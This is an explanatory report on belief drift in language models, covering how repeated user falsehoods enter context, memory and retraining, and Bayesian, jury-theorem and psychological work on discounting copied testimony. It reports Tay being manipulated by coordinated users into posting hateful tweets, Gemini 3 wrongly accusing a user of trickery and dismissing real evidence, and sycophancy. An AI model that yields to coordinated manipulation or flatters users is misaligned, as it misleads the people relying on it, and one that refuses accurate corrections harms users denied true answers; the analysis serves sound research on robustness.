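# Belief drift in AI models when many users repeat the same falsehood

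## What belief drift is and how users' claims reach a model

A large language model answers questions by predicting text, and its answers depend partly on what people have told it. Belief drift is a change in those answers, or in the probability the model assigns to a claim, that the evidence it received does not justify. It can happen when many people tell a model the same falsehood, but a model should change its answers when what many people tell it is true.

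The capital of Australia is Canberra, but many people think it is Sydney. Suppose thousands of a chatbot's users say it is Sydney, some in passing and some to correct the chatbot's answer. Their claim can reach the model through the conversation itself, through a memory that the product keeps between conversations, or through later training on users' messages and their ratings of its answers.

### The conversation itself

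A model's trained knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. For example, training on many sentences about Australia adjusts the weights so that, after the words "The capital of Australia is", the model gives "Canberra" a high probability and "Sydney" a low one, though no single weight stores that fact. The weights stop changing when training ends, so millions of people can use the model on the same day without altering them.

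The calculation also uses the context, which is all the text the model has when it answers, including the conversation so far, any web pages the system has fetched and any memories it has recalled. Context can override trained knowledge because training also teaches a model how later text depends on earlier text. If the first page of a novel makes Sydney the capital, the ministers on page ninety go to work in Sydney, and a model that kept predicting Canberra would predict that page badly. Useful products rely on this too, such as when a user pastes in a train timetable and the answer should come from it. So a user who writes "No, it's Sydney, I live there" adds text that can raise the probability of Sydney in everything that follows.

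A false claim that a user makes in a conversation can affect the model's answers only in that conversation. The model's weights stay the same for the next person who asks. If a thousand people make the same claim in separate conversations, each conversation contains only one person's claim. Web search is the main exception. When a system fetches pages that repeat the falsehood, many people's claims enter one conversation together. While those pages stay online, they can also enter the conversation of anyone who asks a similar question.

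The information in fixed weights also becomes outdated. Every model has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training data contains little or nothing, so it has to rely on the context for later events.

### Stored memory

Memory carries a claim from one conversation into the next. The software saves notes outside the model and adds the relevant ones to the context of later conversations, so the model's weights don't change. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the chatbot can draw on past chats, saved memories, a user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail.

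How long a falsehood lasts in memory depends on how the software stores it. OpenAI keeps a saved memory until the user deletes it, while details drawn from past chats can change as the system updates what to remember. Deleting a chat may not delete a memory saved from it, so a user who wants to remove the falsehood may have to delete both. Switching memory off leaves old chats in place, and OpenAI warns that switching it back on may create new memories from them. Temporary chats do not create memories.

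A single memory entry can affect many later conversations. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a user who corrects a company's outdated name in one file, after which all later conversations with the chatbot Claude use the right name. A wrong name in that file would carry over to all those conversations too.

Personal memory affects one person. Samir Ahmed, who leads OpenAI's personalization team, said in Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) that only the user can see it. But organisations can pool what their members say. OpenAI's *More ways to work with your team and tools in ChatGPT* (2025) announced shared projects, which are workspaces with their own memory of details that members mention. By late 2026 a project could have up to 100 collaborators, and according to OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT*, the chatbot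 can draw on any chat, file or instruction in the project. If one colleague writes that Australia's federal parliament sits in Sydney, the chatbot may draft an itinerary for another colleague that sends a delegation there instead of to Canberra.

Members can also save a ChatGPT response as a project source, so ChatGPT can later draw on its own wrong answer. Errors are harder to find than in personal memory because OpenAI offers no list of what is in a project's memory. To stop ChatGPT from using a particular conversation, someone has to delete it or, where the settings allow, move it out of the project. Errors do stay inside the project, though, because chats outside it cannot refer to its conversations.

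### Retraining

Retraining changes the weights, so a falsehood that remains after retraining reaches everyone who uses the new model. Developers first pre-train the model to predict a very large body of text, which may include public posts by people who think Sydney is Australia's capital. They then shape its answers in post-training, often with example conversations and ratings.

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains which conversations the company may use for training. OpenAI may train on individual users' chats unless they opt out. If someone who has opted out rates an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. It does not train on business customers' content by default. It may train on a shared project on personal accounts only if the owner and every contributor have the training setting switched on.

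A false claim in an eligible conversation can change a model's weights in two ways. The model may train on the text itself, which adds one more example of "Sydney" following "capital of Australia". Or it may train on the user's rating. If a user who is sure the capital is Sydney gives the answer "Canberra" a low rating, training that favours highly rated answers pushes the model away from Canberra, even though nobody added a false sentence to the data.

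A falsehood that is eligible for training may still have little effect, because developers select and filter their training data, which still contains a great many correct sentences about Canberra. But if a falsehood does change a model, it lasts for as long as people use that model, and it may pass to a successor built from the same weights or data. The user can't withdraw it by opting out later, since OpenAI applies an opt-out only to new conversations. Continual learning, in which a developer keeps updating a released model's weights from a stream of new text or feedback, would let a user's claim reach other users' answers sooner.

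### Believing a claim and going along with it

Detecting belief drift requires a way to tell what the model believed before. A model's belief usually means the answer it ranks above the alternatives, or the probability it assigns to a claim, as shown across questions and actions. This definition is operational and implies nothing about inner experience.

For two rival answers, the movement that a piece of text *x* produces is the change in their log odds:

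$$\Delta = \log\frac{P(\text{Sydney}\mid x)}{P(\text{Canberra}\mid x)} - \log\frac{P(\text{Sydney})}{P(\text{Canberra})}$$

In an invented example, the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.90 and Sydney 0.09 before the user speaks, so the odds are ten to one in favour of Canberra. Afterwards it gives them 0.60 and 0.30, and the odds are two to one. The odds have moved towards Sydney by a factor of five, so Δ is log 5, or about 1.6. Canberra is still the most likely answer, so an observer who read only that answer would miss the change.

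Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) measure belief this way in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* In one example, they compare the probabilities of "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" as the next words after "My favourite author is", with and without an earlier sentence about the speaker's taste in reading. They also say it is unclear whether such probabilities match the beliefs that influence what a model does. This is a serious reservation now that models book travel and send messages for people.

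In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) start from Bayesian epistemology, the branch of philosophy that treats belief as a matter of degree and studies how evidence should change it. Evidence confirms a claim if it raises the claim's probability, disconfirms it if it lowers the probability, and is irrelevant if it leaves the probability unchanged. The paper measures a model's degree of belief in three ways: asking the model to state its confidence, reading the probabilities it assigns to words, and sampling, which means asking the same question many times and counting the answers. These measures can disagree. For example, a model might write that it is 95 per cent sure of an answer because confident people write that way, yet give a different answer a third of the time.

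No single reply settles the matter, then, and least of all a reply to the person who made the claim. A model may answer "You're right, it's Sydney" because it has come to prefer that answer, or it may be going along. The user may have asked for a story set in an alternative Australia, or told the model to assume the claim for argument's sake. Or the model may be showing sycophancy, which means giving a user's stated view more weight than its evidence deserves. (Taking a user's word is often perfectly sound. People are good sources on their own names and on where they work.)

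One way to tell whether a model has adopted a claim or is only agreeing with the user is to ask something that depends on the claim without stating it. Suppose a user has said that Sydney is Australia's capital, and later in the same conversation asks for a flight to see the federal parliament sit. A model that was only agreeing is likely to pick Canberra. If it picks Sydney, and also gives Sydney when it fills in a form or corrects a pupil's homework, the claim is functioning as a belief in that conversation. The test is imperfect, since a model that is still playing along would also pick Sydney. Wrong answers across several tasks are therefore better evidence than any single reply, and the strongest evidence is the same wrong answer in a fresh conversation where nobody has mentioned Sydney.

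### Insistence, agreement and copying

"Many users said so" can describe different situations. In one, a single user types the same claim ten times without looking anything up in between. The model then has ten reports in its context, but the last nine are copies, meaning reports that repeat an earlier one and add no new observation.

A thousand users may each tell a model once that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Whether their claims are stronger evidence than a single claim depends on how the users came to believe it. If each had gathered the information separately, so that they did not share errors, their claims would be independent reports. But most people who make this mistake have not checked anything. They assume Sydney is the capital because it is Australia's largest and best-known city.

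A thousand web pages may instead give Sydney as the answer because they all took it from one faulty quiz card. The card is their evidence root, the document from which they all derive, so counting the pages means counting the card a thousand times. Someone with the pages' provenance, the record of where each got its text, could see this at once. A model usually has only the text, and rewording can hide the common origin. The thousand users and the thousand pages produce the same number of statements, so a count alone is little help in telling the two cases apart.

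### Microsoft's Tay

The best-known example of users corrupting a chatbot's output is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and designed to talk like an American aged 18 to 24. Microsoft took it offline sixteen hours later, after it posted tweets that praised Hitler and called the Moon landings a hoax. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised and blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" that had exploited a vulnerability (quoted in Neff and Nagy, 2016, *Talking to Bots*).

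Lee did not say what the vulnerability was. According to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), many of the worst tweets were copies of users' words, which Tay posted when a user typed "repeat after me". Tay wrote others without such a request, including one that called Hitler the inventor of atheism. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* explains the tweets differently, saying that Tay absorbed hate speech as it learned and then produced it on its own. Microsoft had said before the release that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, but that statement describes Tay's design and doesn't establish whether hostile messages from some users changed what Tay wrote to others.

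When Tay copied users' words on command, it was only going along with them. Its unprompted tweets hardly show a settled preference for one answer over its rival either, since The Verge found Tay calling feminism a cancer and professing to love it within the same fifteen hours. Neff and Nagy studied how Twitter users saw Tay and expressly did not try to explain how it worked. They point out that functionally similar code had run in China, as the chatbot XiaoIce, without any such collapse, so the users and the platform clearly mattered. How much of Tay's output came from learning is not publicly known, and the common account that the internet taught a machine to hate in a day goes further than the evidence supports.

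### Two opposite failures

A model that ignored everything users told it, which a developer thinking only of Tay might want, would also reject true corrections. Kazakhstan renamed its capital Nur-Sultan in 2019 and restored the old name, Astana, in September 2022. A model with a knowledge cutoff in early 2022 learned that the capital is Nur-Sultan. Users who tell it that the capital is Astana are right, but their messages, like the ones about Sydney, are short, confident, without proof, and contrary to what the model learned in training.

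A model that accepts all such messages absorbs falsehoods, such as the claim that Sydney is Australia's capital, but one that rejects them all also rejects true news. Models have denied real events that took place after their cutoff. The goal is calibrated resistance, which means that a model changes a belief as much as the evidence warrants, so unsupported repetition has little effect. Making a model more stubborn or more agreeable in general only replaces some errors with others. To get both capitals right, it has to respond to something other than the number of users who object.

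## How much evidence repeated assertion carries

The number of people who repeat a claim is evidence for it only if that many people would be more likely to repeat it if it were true than if it were false. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, uses the ratio of those two likelihoods to calculate how much a belief should change.

### Bayes' rule for testimony

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to book a table at a restaurant in Canberra, and the chatbot's context contains a report that the restaurant has closed for good. Write *C* for the claim that it has closed and *R* for the report. Bayes' rule gives the probability, after the report, that the claim is true and that it is false:

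$$P(C\mid R)=\frac{P(R\mid C)\,P(C)}{P(R)},\qquad P(\neg C\mid R)=\frac{P(R\mid \neg C)\,P(\neg C)}{P(R)}$$

Dividing the first equation by the second cancels *P(R)*, the overall probability of such a report, which is usually hard to estimate. The result is the odds form of the rule:

$$\frac{P(C\mid R)}{P(\neg C\mid R)}=\frac{P(R\mid C)}{P(R\mid \neg C)}\times\frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)}$$

The odds that the claim is true after the report equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. The report raises the odds if the ratio is above one, lowers them if it is below one, and leaves them unchanged if it equals one.

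The numbers in this example are invented. The restaurant was doing well when the model's information ended, so the prior probability that it has closed is 0.001, or odds of 1 to 999. The reports come from people who only glanced at it. If it has closed, 60 per cent of them say so. If it is still trading, 40 per cent say it has closed, because they passed when the lights were off. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so a single report raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.0015.

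If a second person who knows nothing of the first passes by on another day and reports the same thing, that report multiplies the odds by 1.5 again. Ten independent reports multiply them by about 58 and bring the probability to about 0.055. Twenty multiply them by about 3,300 and bring it to about 0.77. The claim becomes more likely than not at the eighteenth report. Weak evidence therefore accumulates quickly when it is independent, and a model would be wrong to dismiss twenty such reports because each is unreliable on its own.

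Now suppose only one person walked past, and the other nineteen read that person's post and passed it on. Those nineteen would have passed it on whether or not the restaurant had closed. Their reports therefore have a likelihood ratio of one, and the probability stays at 0.0015 however many there are.

Both cases follow from one rule, which is to judge each new report in the light of those already received:

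$$\frac{P(R_1,R_2\mid C)}{P(R_1,R_2\mid \neg C)}=\frac{P(R_1\mid C)}{P(R_1\mid \neg C)}\times\frac{P(R_2\mid R_1,C)}{P(R_2\mid R_1,\neg C)}$$

The last factor is again 1.5 for independent reports and 1 for a pure copy. It is also close to 1 when the same user repeats a claim for the tenth time, since someone who has typed it nine times will probably type it again whether or not it is true. Repetition does rule out a typo, and persistence may be weak evidence that the user has a reason for the claim.

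### Popular misconceptions and raw counts

Reports from people who share a misconception can have a likelihood ratio close to one even if those people have never spoken to each other. Someone who assumes that Sydney is Australia's capital would say so whether or not it was. Suppose 98 users in 100 have never checked and half of those assume Sydney, while the other two looked it up and give the right answer. If Sydney were the capital, 51 users in 100 would name it. Since it isn't, 49 do. The likelihood ratio is 51/49, or about 1.04.

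A ratio like that hardly matters in one conversation but can be badly misleading when many reports are combined. If a developer treated a thousand such reports as independent and multiplied their ratios, the odds that the claim is true would rise by a factor of more than 10<sup>17</sup>. If the true ratio were 0.98, as it might be for a claim that hoaxers enjoy spreading, the same thousand reports would divide the odds by about 600 million. Hardly anyone could estimate the ratio for a popular belief precisely enough to know which case applies.

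A chatbot's large audience also makes repetition hard to interpret, because thousands of people can make even a very rare error. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If one in 100,000 of them told its chatbot the same falsehood, that would be 12,000 people. To use that count as evidence, a developer would have to know how many people would make the same claim if it were true.

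Reports that contradict a claim also count as evidence. Suppose thirty people pass the restaurant, and twenty report that it has closed while ten report that it is open. Each report that it is open has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 divided by 0.6, which exactly cancels one report that it has closed. The thirty reports are therefore equivalent to ten reports that it has closed and none that it is open, so the probability that it has closed is 0.055. A system that counted only the twenty would put the probability at 0.77. Chatbots are vulnerable to this error because users who agree with an answer have little reason to write back, so most agreement goes unrecorded.

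### The effective number of reports

Most groups of reports fall somewhere between full independence and pure copying. Several of the passers-by may have seen the dark restaurant for themselves but on the same public holiday, when a thriving restaurant would also have been dark, so part of their error would be shared.

A standard formula from survey statistics converts such a group into an equivalent number of independent reports. Suppose *k* people each estimate a quantity, every estimate has variance *v*, and the errors of any two estimates have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is *v*[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]/*k*. An average of *n* independent estimates has variance *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

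$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

As *k* grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/*r*, because averaging removes the errors people make separately but not the error they share. At a correlation of 0.2, the limit is five, and a thousand reports count as 4.98 independent ones.

The table applies this to the restaurant by raising 1.5 to the power of the effective number. Each entry is the probability that the restaurant has closed.

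| Reports received | Independent | Correlation of 0.2 | Copies of one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.0042 | 0.0015 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.0054 | 0.0015 |
| 1,000 | above 0.9999 | 0.0075 | 0.0015 |

The middle column is an approximation. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026), a paper about pooling reports from AI agents, shows that the discount is exact when the reports are numerical estimates with Gaussian (bell-curve) errors, equal variances and the same correlation between every pair. Reports that a restaurant is open or closed are not numerical estimates, and real correlations vary from pair to pair.

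The answer also depends heavily on *r*. At a correlation of 0.05, the thousand reports would count as almost twenty, and the probability would be about 0.74 instead of 0.0075. A model, or the people who build it, would therefore need a rough estimate of how much error the reports share, not just evidence that some is shared.

### Jury theorems

The classic argument for trusting a majority is Condorcet's jury theorem. It concerns a jury deciding between two possibilities, such as guilty and not guilty. Each juror has the same probability of being right, which is greater than one half, and once the truth is fixed, one juror's vote gives no information about another's. As the jury grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty. If each juror is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of eleven is right about 75 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 per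 cent.

The passers-by in Canberra are jurors of this kind. Each is right 60 per cent of the time whether the claim is true or false, so each report has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Enough unanimous reports could overcome any prior short of certainty.

*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) disputes Condorcet's assumption that the votes are independent once the truth is fixed, because real jurors all see the same evidence. An observer who knows that the defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors have voted to acquit will infer that the evidence is misleading, and will expect the eleventh to acquit as well. Under Condorcet's assumption, the observer could infer nothing about the eleventh vote from the first ten.

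In their model, the truth affects jurors' votes only through the shared evidence. Given that evidence, jurors vote independently, and each has a better than even chance of interpreting it as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, the majority becomes increasingly likely to reach the ideal interpretation. But that interpretation can be wrong, for instance if the wind has carried an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. The probability that the majority is right therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, and adding jurors cannot raise it above that.

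The same limit applies to what someone should believe after hearing a unanimous verdict. If *a* is the probability that the evidence points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and *b* the probability that it does so when the defendant is innocent, the likelihood ratio of the verdict approaches *a/b* as the jury grows:

$$\frac{P(\text{guilty}\mid\text{all vote guilty})}{P(\text{innocent}\mid\text{all vote guilty})}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{a}{b}\times\frac{P(\text{guilty})}{P(\text{innocent})}$$

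Dietrich and List conclude that if that limit is below the standard for conviction, even ten million jurors who all vote guilty cannot meet the standard.

Suppose nobody walks past the restaurant and everyone judges from one photograph posted online. A photograph of a closed restaurant looks like a closed restaurant 95 per cent of the time, and a photograph of an open one does so 5 per cent of the time. Each viewer has a 60 per cent chance of reading the picture correctly. If twenty viewers all say the restaurant has closed, the probability that it has closed rises to about 0.019, and it is still about 0.019 if a million say so. If twenty people had each gone to look and all said it had closed, the probability would have risen to 0.77.

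Earlier work had allowed for jurors who follow an opinion leader. In those models, as Dietrich and List describe them, the probability that the majority is right still approaches 1 as the jury grows, but more slowly, provided the votes are not too highly correlated. When jurors share evidence, that probability approaches a limit below 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, much of the later research tries either to put Condorcet's conclusions on better premises or to derive rival ones. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a rival conclusion, that large groups are fallible but still do better than small ones. This fits the photograph example, where the first few extra viewers help because they correct one another's misreadings.

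When thousands of users picked up a falsehood from the same article, the number who repeat it soon stops mattering as evidence. It is more useful to know how often such an article would appear if its claim were false.

### Reports that add no information

A model seldom knows whether twenty reports came from twenty walks or from one picture. Bara defines the difference without mentioning wording or authorship. Let Θ be the fact in question, *R* the reports a system has already taken into account, and *Z* a new report. The new report adds nothing if

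$$I(\Theta;Z\mid R)=0$$

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much someone who already has *R* can learn about Θ from *Z*. When it is zero, adding *Z* does not change the probabilities for Θ. Bara calls such a report an epistemic Sybil extension, after the Sybil attack in computer security, where one participant poses as many.

This definition depends on what information the system already has. A translation of a news story adds nothing for a system that has fully absorbed the original, but may add a lot for one that has not. Even a fluent new argument adds nothing if its author drew only on material the system has already used.

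Mathematically, summaries, translations and critiques of a document cannot together contain more information about the fact than the document does, but they can contain more than the first summary did. If ten people each read a long report and make different mistakes, comparing their notes recovers some of what each missed. Documents derived from one source therefore together carry more evidence than a single report, but less than the same number of independent reports.

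A system that has only the text of the reports cannot always distinguish copied reports from independent ones, as Bara proves with a small example. A claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each report about it is right 70 per cent of the time. Two reports say that it is true. The correct probability that the claim is true is 0.700 if the second report is a copy and about 0.845 if it is independent. The text is identical in both cases, so a rule that uses only the text must give the same answer. The best compromise is the midpoint, which is off by about 0.072 in either case. The rule in this proof is also given the reports' reliability, information a chatbot usually doesn't have.

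Despite the proof, identical phrasing is often a good clue to copying, as Bara accepts. A system that knew how common copying was could set a compromise that was right on average. But anyone trying to deceive the system could then change how common copying was, or hide the copying by rewording.

Bara tested these ideas with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. The model read short memos about invented companies, so it could not have learned the answers in training. Each memo gave one business segment's revenue outright, a second as a percentage of the first and a third as growth over an earlier quarter, and the model had to work out the total. The memos were slightly inaccurate, so even a correct total could differ from the company's true revenue. A statistical rule then pooled the model's estimates and produced an interval that should contain the true revenue 95 per cent of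 the time.

The interval based on one estimate from one memo contained the truth in 94.0 per cent of 300 cases. When 32 estimates from the same memo were pooled as if they were independent, the interval contained the truth in only 26.3 per cent. Pooling hardly improved the estimate, but it narrowed the interval as though 32 separate sources had agreed. Under a rule that allowed for the shared memo, the interval still contained the truth in between 85 and 94 per cent of cases.

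In a second test, the number of estimates stayed at 16 while the number of separate memos rose from one to 16. Coverage for the rule that assumed independence rose from 40.0 to 92.7 per cent, matching the rule that tracked the memos. Because the number of estimates did not change, this is good evidence that the shared source caused the failure.

Even the rule that allowed for the shared memo was somewhat overconfident, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes when it reread the memo. Bara estimated the correlation between these reading errors at 0.719. Combined with the memo's shared inaccuracy, this implies an overall correlation of about 0.81. By the formula above, 32 estimates then count as about 1.2 independent ones. A corrected rule brought coverage back to between 94.0 and 95.3 per cent, although Bara decided to test it only after the simpler rule had failed.

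The last experiment tested whether a common method for removing duplicates, which groups texts by similarity, could infer how many sources lay behind four reports. A program first replaced the explanation attached to each estimate with stock wording, without changing the estimate. Changing the wording moved the inferred number of sources by 1.4 on average, while changing the actual number from one to four moved it by 0.04. The wording was deliberately artificial, so these figures show how badly the method can fail, not how often it fails in practice.

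All of these results come from one small model and one kind of document. They describe the rules used to pool the model's answers, not what the model itself came to believe. Later experiments in this report address the model's beliefs. Knowing the sources does not fully solve the problem. As Bara points out, two datasets with no recorded link may have sampled the same population, and people who gain influence by appearing independent have a reason to hide what they copied.

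### How people judge repetition and consensus

Language models learn from text that people wrote, and people are poor at discounting repetition. A 1977 study by Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino found that people rate repeated statements as more valid than new ones. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

Repetition can also distort people's estimates of how many others hold a view. In *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007) gave 177 students comments from a supposed focus group on preserving open land in New Jersey. Some read one comment in favour, some read three from three people, and some read the same three attributed to one person. The students then estimated what percentage of the state's homeowners were in favour. The average estimates were 57 per cent after one comment, 66 per cent after three comments from one person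 and 72 per cent after three comments from three people.

The students noticed who was speaking, but they gave the repetitive speaker too much weight. Across their studies, Weaver and colleagues put the influence of one person speaking three times at 90 per cent of that of three people. In the New Jersey study, however, the repetitive speaker raised the estimate by 9 points and the three speakers raised it by 15, so the repetitive speaker's effect was about 60 per cent as large. The 90 per cent appears to compare the full ratings, including the part that a single comment would have produced.

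Another of the experiments, with 305 participants, is closer to pure copying. Participants who saw one party member's email printed three times, as if by a software quirk, estimated that 44 per cent of the party agreed with it, while those who saw it once estimated 38 per cent. The effect was small (standardised difference *d* = 0.28), but it remained among participants who correctly said that the three texts were identical and came from one person.

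Prior knowledge protected students against the effect of repetition, but only for a short time. Three comments from one member of an invented Belgian party raised the estimated support for a more moderate policy from 43 to 63 per cent (*d* = 1.08). When the party was the US Republican Party, whose position the students knew, repetition made no significant difference. In a further study, Princeton students judged how much their fellow students wanted professional schools, an idea they knew was unpopular there. Repetition had no significant effect if they answered at once, but it raised their estimates if they first spent about five minutes on an unrelated article (*d* = 0.64). Weaver and colleagues' explanation is that the opinion still felt familiar after the delay, but the reason for the familiarity had faded.

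These experiments measured how popular people thought an opinion was, not whether they thought a claim was true. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) asked about the claim itself in *The Illusion of Consensus*. In each experiment, 240 people read invented articles. The articles in the first experiment were about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four articles that said it would, each citing a different expert, and one that said it would not. A second group read the same five articles, except that the four positive ones all cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side.

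On a scale from 0 to 100, the group with four experts was 15 points more confident in the improvement than the group that read one article on each side, and the group with one expert cited four times was 13 points more confident. Most participants could pick out which experts the articles had cited, so they had not overlooked the repetition.

These readers may have been reasonable, because four journalists who choose the same expert may each have checked that the expert is sound, in which case the four articles are not pure copies. To make this explanation less plausible, Yousif and colleagues replaced the articles with essays about a Swedish tax by students, who are in no position to verify economic claims. The gaps were almost the same, at 12 and 11 points. In another experiment, half of the participants said beforehand that separate sources were more believable than a single shared one.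 Even among them, the two kinds of agreement did not differ significantly in effect, but the observed gains were 20 and 14 points, and with only about 40 people in each group the experiment could have missed a real difference.

People did much better with an event that anyone could have seen. When the articles were about a bear on a school campus, agreement among several witnesses raised confidence by 23 points, while several articles citing one witness raised it by only 4. People seem to understand the difference between many witnesses and one, but often fail to apply it to experts and forecasts.

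Economists call the same mistake correlation neglect and have measured it in tasks with an exact right answer. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Enke and Zimmermann asked people to estimate how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers, A to D, each produced an unbiased but noisy estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and three reports, each the average of A's estimate and one other computer's.

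A round that Enke and Zimmermann use as an illustration in the 2013 working paper shows the trap. The four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, and their average is 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, which average 9.88 because computer A's high estimate is in all four. Undoing the overlap takes only arithmetic: double the 10.5, subtract 12, and the hidden 9 comes back. The median answer was 7.95 in the first group and 9.2 in the second. (The true number was 10, so in that round the mistake happened to bring people closer.)

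Enke and Zimmermann score each participant on a scale where 0 means fully correcting for the overlap between reports and 1 means ignoring it. In the published experiment, with 47 people in each group, the median score was 0.68 for those who saw overlapping reports and 0.05 for those who did not. With the stakes tripled, the median for overlapping reports was still 0.65, so a lack of effort is not a good explanation. In a simpler version of the task, the median fell to 0.00. Scores also varied widely between people. A statistical model with two types of participant put about a sixth of them near 0 and the rest around 0.8.

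People can also give repeated reports too little weight. Hossain and Okui (2019), in *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, found that people give too much weight to signals with moderate or strong correlation but too little to signals with weak correlation. Someone who heard twenty nearly independent reports about the restaurant would therefore tend to believe them less than they should.

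## When a model should update and when it should hold firm

Calibrated resistance means changing a belief by as much as the evidence warrants, and the likelihood ratio makes this exact. Let *E* be everything a model has received that bears on a claim *C*, including denials and anything it knows about where the reports came from. The evidence warrants a change in log odds of

$$\lambda=\log\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid \neg C)}$$

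A model has calibrated resistance if the change in its log odds, Δ, equals λ for every body of evidence it might receive. The model updates too little if Δ is smaller in size than λ, and too much if Δ is larger.

The equality has to hold in each case, not just on average. Twenty independent reports that the Canberra restaurant has closed have a λ of about 8.1, while one report and nineteen copies of it have a λ of about 0.4. A model that moved by 4.3 both times would match the average but update too little on the independent reports and too much on the copied ones.

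A model often can't tell which of these cases it faces, so λ has to reflect that uncertainty. Twenty passers-by who are each right only 60 per cent of the time will hardly ever all agree unless something other than the truth makes them. If the model allows even a 1 per cent chance that all twenty reports come from a single passer-by, the ratio for the whole set falls from about 3,300 to about 1.5, because unanimity among such poor witnesses is a sign of copying. Agreement would be much less suspicious among witnesses who are right 95 per cent of the time.

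The definition covers only the change in belief, so a model can respond perfectly to new evidence and still be badly wrong because its prior was absurd. Calibrated resistance also does not guarantee true answers, because an update is warranted if the support available at the time justified it, even if the new answer later proves false.

### Fixed facts, changing facts and facts only users can know

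How much a model should trust its prior depends on the kind of fact. Some facts are fixed, such as whether 91 is prime or where Australia's parliament sat in 1950. The model may have learned them wrongly, but they can't have changed since its training cutoff. Other facts change, such as who holds an office or what Kazakhstan calls its capital. Some facts are known only to users, such as the name of someone's manager or whether the road outside flooded this morning.

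Suppose an office changes hands once every five years on average, a rate of 0.2 a year. If changes are equally likely at any moment, the chance of at least one change in *t* years is 1 − *e*<sup>−0.2*t*</sup>, which is about 0.18 after one year. If two users then independently report that someone new holds the office, and each report has a likelihood ratio of 9, the odds rise from 0.22 to about 18 and the probability to about 0.95. The table gives the same calculation for other intervals and for a fixed fact, where the model starts with a one-in-a-million chance that its answer is wrong.

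| Time since the cutoff | Before any report | After one report | After two independent reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.017 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| 1 year | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 2 years | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 4 years | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Fixed fact | 0.000001 | 0.000009 | 0.00008 |

After four years, the model should treat its old answer as doubtful even if nobody has objected to it. If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability stays at the value in the middle column. The constant rate is a simplification, since many offices change hands on a schedule. If the training data shows that an election was due shortly after the cutoff, the model should give a change around that date a much higher probability.

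A tiny prior for a falsehood protects a fixed fact less than it seems to. Seven independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, would overcome odds of a million to one against it. A model should still hold that Australia's capital is Canberra because most people who say Sydney share an assumption, so their reports have a likelihood ratio close to one.

The model's accuracy on similar questions also has to justify the figure of one in a million. If a model gets one in a thousand questions of a certain kind wrong, its prior probability of error is 0.001, and the same two reports raise it to about 0.075. If the model is wrong a fifth of the time on an obscure subject, such as the birthplaces of minor poets, the two reports raise the probability to about 0.95. Two informed users should then change the model's answer, even though a poet's birthplace, like a fact of arithmetic, never changes.

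One report is usually enough reason for a model to believe a fact about a user's own life. Suppose a user says that her manager is called Priya. Any particular name has a low prior probability, perhaps one in a thousand, but a user who was mistaken or lying could have given any of 999 wrong names, so she would rarely have said Priya by chance. If users are right about their manager's name 98 per cent of the time and their errors are spread evenly over the other names, these two effects cancel and the probability that the manager is Priya is 0.98. The same reasoning doesn't support a claim that Australia's capital is Sydney, because people who get the capital wrong mostly name Sydney.

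A model should be more careful when a user could gain from a false claim, such as claiming to be a doctor to get a restricted answer. It should also apply what a user says about their own situation only to that user. If one user says Priya is their manager, the model should not assume that she also manages a user at another company.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried an early version of Google's Gemini 3 and could not persuade it that the year was 2025. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a review of the model, quotes his account. Gemini accused him of trying to trick it. When he showed it articles and images, it called them AI-generated and pointed to small details as supposed proof. He then realised that he had left the search tool off. Once he switched it on, Gemini searched and accepted that he had been right.

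Gemini 3 started with a poor prior, since it should have thought 2025 likely before Karpathy typed anything. Its pre-training data ran only through 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. Developers need time to turn such data into a product, and people then use the product for months or years, so a model that is answering a question is almost certainly running well after its cutoff.

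Once the model suspected a trick, Karpathy's evidence became useless. He could easily produce articles dated 2025 if the year was 2025, but he could also produce them if it was 2024 and he was a skilled hoaxer. Each article therefore had a likelihood ratio close to one, and adding more would not have helped. Search results resolved the disagreement because Karpathy did not control them. A model that suspects a user should look for evidence that the user could not have made.

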